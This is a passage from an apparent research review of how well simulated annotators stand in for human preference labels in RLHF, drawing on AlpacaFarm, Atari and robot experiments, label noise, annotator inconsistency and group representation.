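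Random flips explain part of the gap. Under the rule for independent errors, 10,000 labels with 25% reversed are equivalent to 2,500 clean ones. GPT-4's consistent labels were more useful for training, although they had not revealed the danger of optimising too far. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. Human inconsistency should be reproduced in a simulator for testing methods but avoided in labels for a finished product.

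However, consistency can't be the whole explanation. Human labels were much less consistent than GPT-4's but trained a better policy, presumably because they reflected what the human judges wanted. More labels from GPT-4 wouldn't necessarily close that gap.

The study has other limits. It used one base model and fairly simple instructions without follow-up questions, and all its language models date from 2023 or earlier. Its simulated annotators were also much more capable than the policy being trained. As the researchers point out, a developer training a state-of-the-art model has no stronger model to use as the annotator.

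### People judging robots and games

In robot control and games, human labels have sometimes done worse and sometimes better than labels from the gold reward. Christiano and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated robot tasks with 700 human labels and compared them with policies trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient.

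On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels were clearly better than simulated ones. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which apparently helped it learn to walk. The built-in reward included a similar but less useful bonus. The human labels therefore departed from the gold reward, yet the policy trained on them collected more of it. A simulation that treats every departure from the gold reward as an error can't predict this result.

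The pattern in seven Atari games was similar. With 5,500 labels each, human feedback usually did about as well as synthetic feedback or slightly worse, and it often matched synthetic feedback that used 40% fewer labels. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. The policy trained on their labels beat one trained on the real score, because the score-trained policy rarely overtook a car by chance and so had little to learn from. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

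Some of the difference may come from timing. A program labels each pair immediately, but contractors worked at uneven rates, so their labels were concentrated in particular stages of training. Christiano and colleagues attribute one robot's irregular progress to a contractor who departed from the usual schedule. None of SimTeacher's fault settings reproduces these timing effects, because they change only the content of the labels.

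#### Comparing the learned rewards

Ibarz and colleagues examined the reward models to learn why people's labels did worse than simulated ones in some Atari games. They distinguish four possible causes: the reward model fits its labels badly, the policy fails to maximise the learned reward, the annotator makes mistakes, or the annotator wants something other than points. If a program labels exactly according to the score, only the first two can occur. Adding random mistakes introduces the third, but the fourth requires real people or a second gold reward.

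For each game, the researchers plotted the learned reward against the real score over clips of 25 steps and stretches of 1,000 steps. If the two agree perfectly, all points lie on a straight line. In Enduro, the models trained on human labels and those trained on synthetic labels both came close to this. In Q*bert, human labels did not capture small differences, such as whether the character had covered one tile or two, but the errors mattered little over 1,000 steps.

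In Montezuma's Revenge, the model trained on human labels failed. People penalised the character's death, which does not reduce the score, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, people cared so much about hitting the ball that the policy sometimes benefited from dropping it to get an easy hit after the restart. People also preferred clips in which the character seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This preference could have helped in games where points are rare, but it trapped the policy in repetitive behaviour.

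People's good intentions therefore helped on Ant and Enduro but hurt on Montezuma's Revenge. Randomly flipping labels can only lower performance on average, so a degradation curve based on random flips gives the wrong direction of effect for Ant and Enduro and the wrong cause for Montezuma's Revenge.

The comparison of reward models somewhat favours the simulated annotator. The researchers picked the most successful run with synthetic labels but had only one run with human labels. The synthetic reward models also learned from extra labels that automatically marked an expert's play as preferred. Neither advantage can explain why people penalised deaths, but both make the synthetic models look more reliable than they would in a like-for-like test.

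### When most labels contradict the gold reward

Most of the human labels for Adroit, the simulated robot hand, contradict the built-in reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* treats these contradictions as noise that limits how well its method can perform.

If the labels were correct answers with 60% flipped at random, a method that treated them as correct would learn the opposite of the task. In the same paper, all preference-based methods did worse on a simulated four-legged robot as the share of flipped labels approached 50%.

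Yet the policies trained on the Adroit labels scored well on the built-in reward:

| Method | First dataset (60% contradictions) | Second dataset (55%) |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own method | 70.2 | 89.0 |
| DPPO | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| LiRE | 4.5 | 14.4 |

There are at least two possible explanations for this. People may have judged something that helps with the task over time but doesn't show up in the reward for a short clip, such as whether the hand held the pen securely. A built-in reward can also include things that people can't see, which is why Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large torques from their robot tasks.

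The labels may also have had little influence on the result. The policies learned from recorded movements, and this training can produce good behaviour even from wrong rewards because it keeps the policy close to the recordings. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* mentions this problem, known as the *survival instinct*, as a reason for running its main experiments on other data. On the Adroit tasks, its method also included a term that rewards imitating the recordings. But LiRE's low scores show that good recordings don't guarantee a good policy. The paper attributes these scores to LiRE's need to reuse the same clips.

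Two checks would help distinguish noise from a different criterion. The first is to measure whether contradictions between people's choices and the built-in reward become rarer as the reward gap between clips widens. They should if people were guessing or found the clips too close to call, but they could remain common if people used another criterion. The second is to show the same pairs to new annotators. Guesses would not repeat, while people with a shared criterion would agree with one another and still contradict the reward.

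Without such checks, "60% noise" measures how far the labels depart from the gold reward, and it doesn't show that the annotators made mistakes. An experimenter who simulated this figure by flipping 60% of labels would create annotators who prefer the robot's worse behavior in most comparisons.

### Answers that people may not give twice

A simulated annotator with a flip probability has a fixed preference and sometimes reports it wrongly. Ghafouri and colleagues object that real annotators may have no settled preference and may form one only when asked. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed 18.6% of majority labels about harm. If so, the label treated as correct depends on which annotators are considered reliable.

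Some of these changes would happen by chance, because removing any annotators can reverse a close vote. If five people split three to two, removing two at random reverses the majority 30% of the time. A filter for inconsistency is therefore informative to the extent that it changes more labels than removing the same number of people at random would.

Researchers who simulate inconsistent annotators should distinguish misreported preferences from missing ones. Suppose one annotator reverses 25% of their answers at random on all pairs, while another is certain about half of the pairs and picks at random on the other half. If asked about the same pair twice, the first gives the same answer 62.5% of the time on average and the second 75%. Collecting more labels helps with the first annotator because the errors average out. With the second, more labels confirm that the annotator has no preference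 on half of the pairs, and a method that pushes the policy towards one response in those pairs is fitting random choices.

AlpacaFarm's flips resemble the first annotator, but its human data contain signs of the second. Crowdworkers could mark a response as only slightly better, and did so on about 18% of pairs, although they were instructed to use this option as little as possible. The researchers converted these answers into ordinary preferences for training.

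People's standards can also drift while they work. Kharyal and colleagues simulated one form of this drift, based on research into how people recalibrate their standards over time. Early in training, when most behaviour is bad, the simulated annotator uses several classes to separate degrees of badness. Later it merges them and adds new classes for better behaviour. These changes to the rating scale never affect which of two clips the annotator prefers. This kind of drift also helps the learner, because it provides finer distinctions when the learner needs them.

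Fatigue could raise the error rate as a session goes on. The eight participants in the rating study reported a low average workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. This suggests that 100 ratings don't exhaust people, but it is weak evidence about the contractors in the Atari experiments, who supplied thousands of labels. A simulation could increase the flip probability with each label, but estimating a realistic rate of increase would require repeating questions to the same people over a long session.

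### Representing particular people

A simulator can predict the majority's choices well and still misrepresent everyone else. Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer A and 20% always prefer B. A simulator that always chooses A agrees with the majority vote of three randomly chosen annotators 90% of the time. A fourth randomly chosen annotator agrees with that vote only 74% of the time, so the simulator scores higher than a person by never choosing the minority's answer.

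AlpacaFarm's agreement figures come from this kind of test. One of its GPT-4 prompts agreed with the human majority on 68% of pairs, compared with 66% for the held-out person. This makes the prompt a good predictor of the majority, but not a more realistic simulation of an individual annotator. Dubois and colleagues decided against using single prompts because a single prompt lacks the variation found between people.

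Most of the differences among the 13 simulated annotators came from whether they used GPT-4, ChatGPT or Davinci003, and those that used the same model tended to agree with one another. There is no reason to expect disagreements between three OpenAI models to match those between groups of people. The pool did reproduce some average human preferences. People preferred the longer response 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. For responses with lists, the figures were 69% and 63%. But these averages don't show whether the simulated annotators disagree with one another in the same way people do.

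The human annotators were also a narrower group than a random sample. The researchers tested 34 crowdworkers on 25 questions to which most of the paper's five student authors had given the same answer. They kept the 16 who agreed with the authors most, and later dismissed one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. Such screening removes careless workers, but it can also remove people whose preferences differ. Validating a simulator against the remaining workers therefore tests how well it imitates people who already think somewhat like the researchers.

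Earlier experiments provide even weaker evidence about user groups. Chakraborty and colleagues told GPT-4 to prefer simple or expert answers to check whether a training method served both instructions. The instructions didn't need to describe real groups for this test, so the results can't show how large or distinct such groups are. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* did include real participants when it compared detailed and generic personas, but the added details brought the simulated answers no closer to the human ones.

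A better test would measure, separately for each group, how accurately the simulator predicts each person's labels on pairs it hasn't seen. A high average accuracy can hide a group for which the simulator does no better than chance. An experimenter who relied on the average could conclude that a policy serves this group even though the simulation contains no information about what its members want.

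A simulator can also have low accuracy for a group because the group's members answer inconsistently. If someone is equally unsure about every pair and gives the same answer only 62.5% of the time when asked twice, no simulator can predict their answers correctly more than 75% of the time. Researchers therefore need repeated labels from each group to tell whether a simulator has failed to learn the group's preferences or has reached the limit set by this inconsistency.
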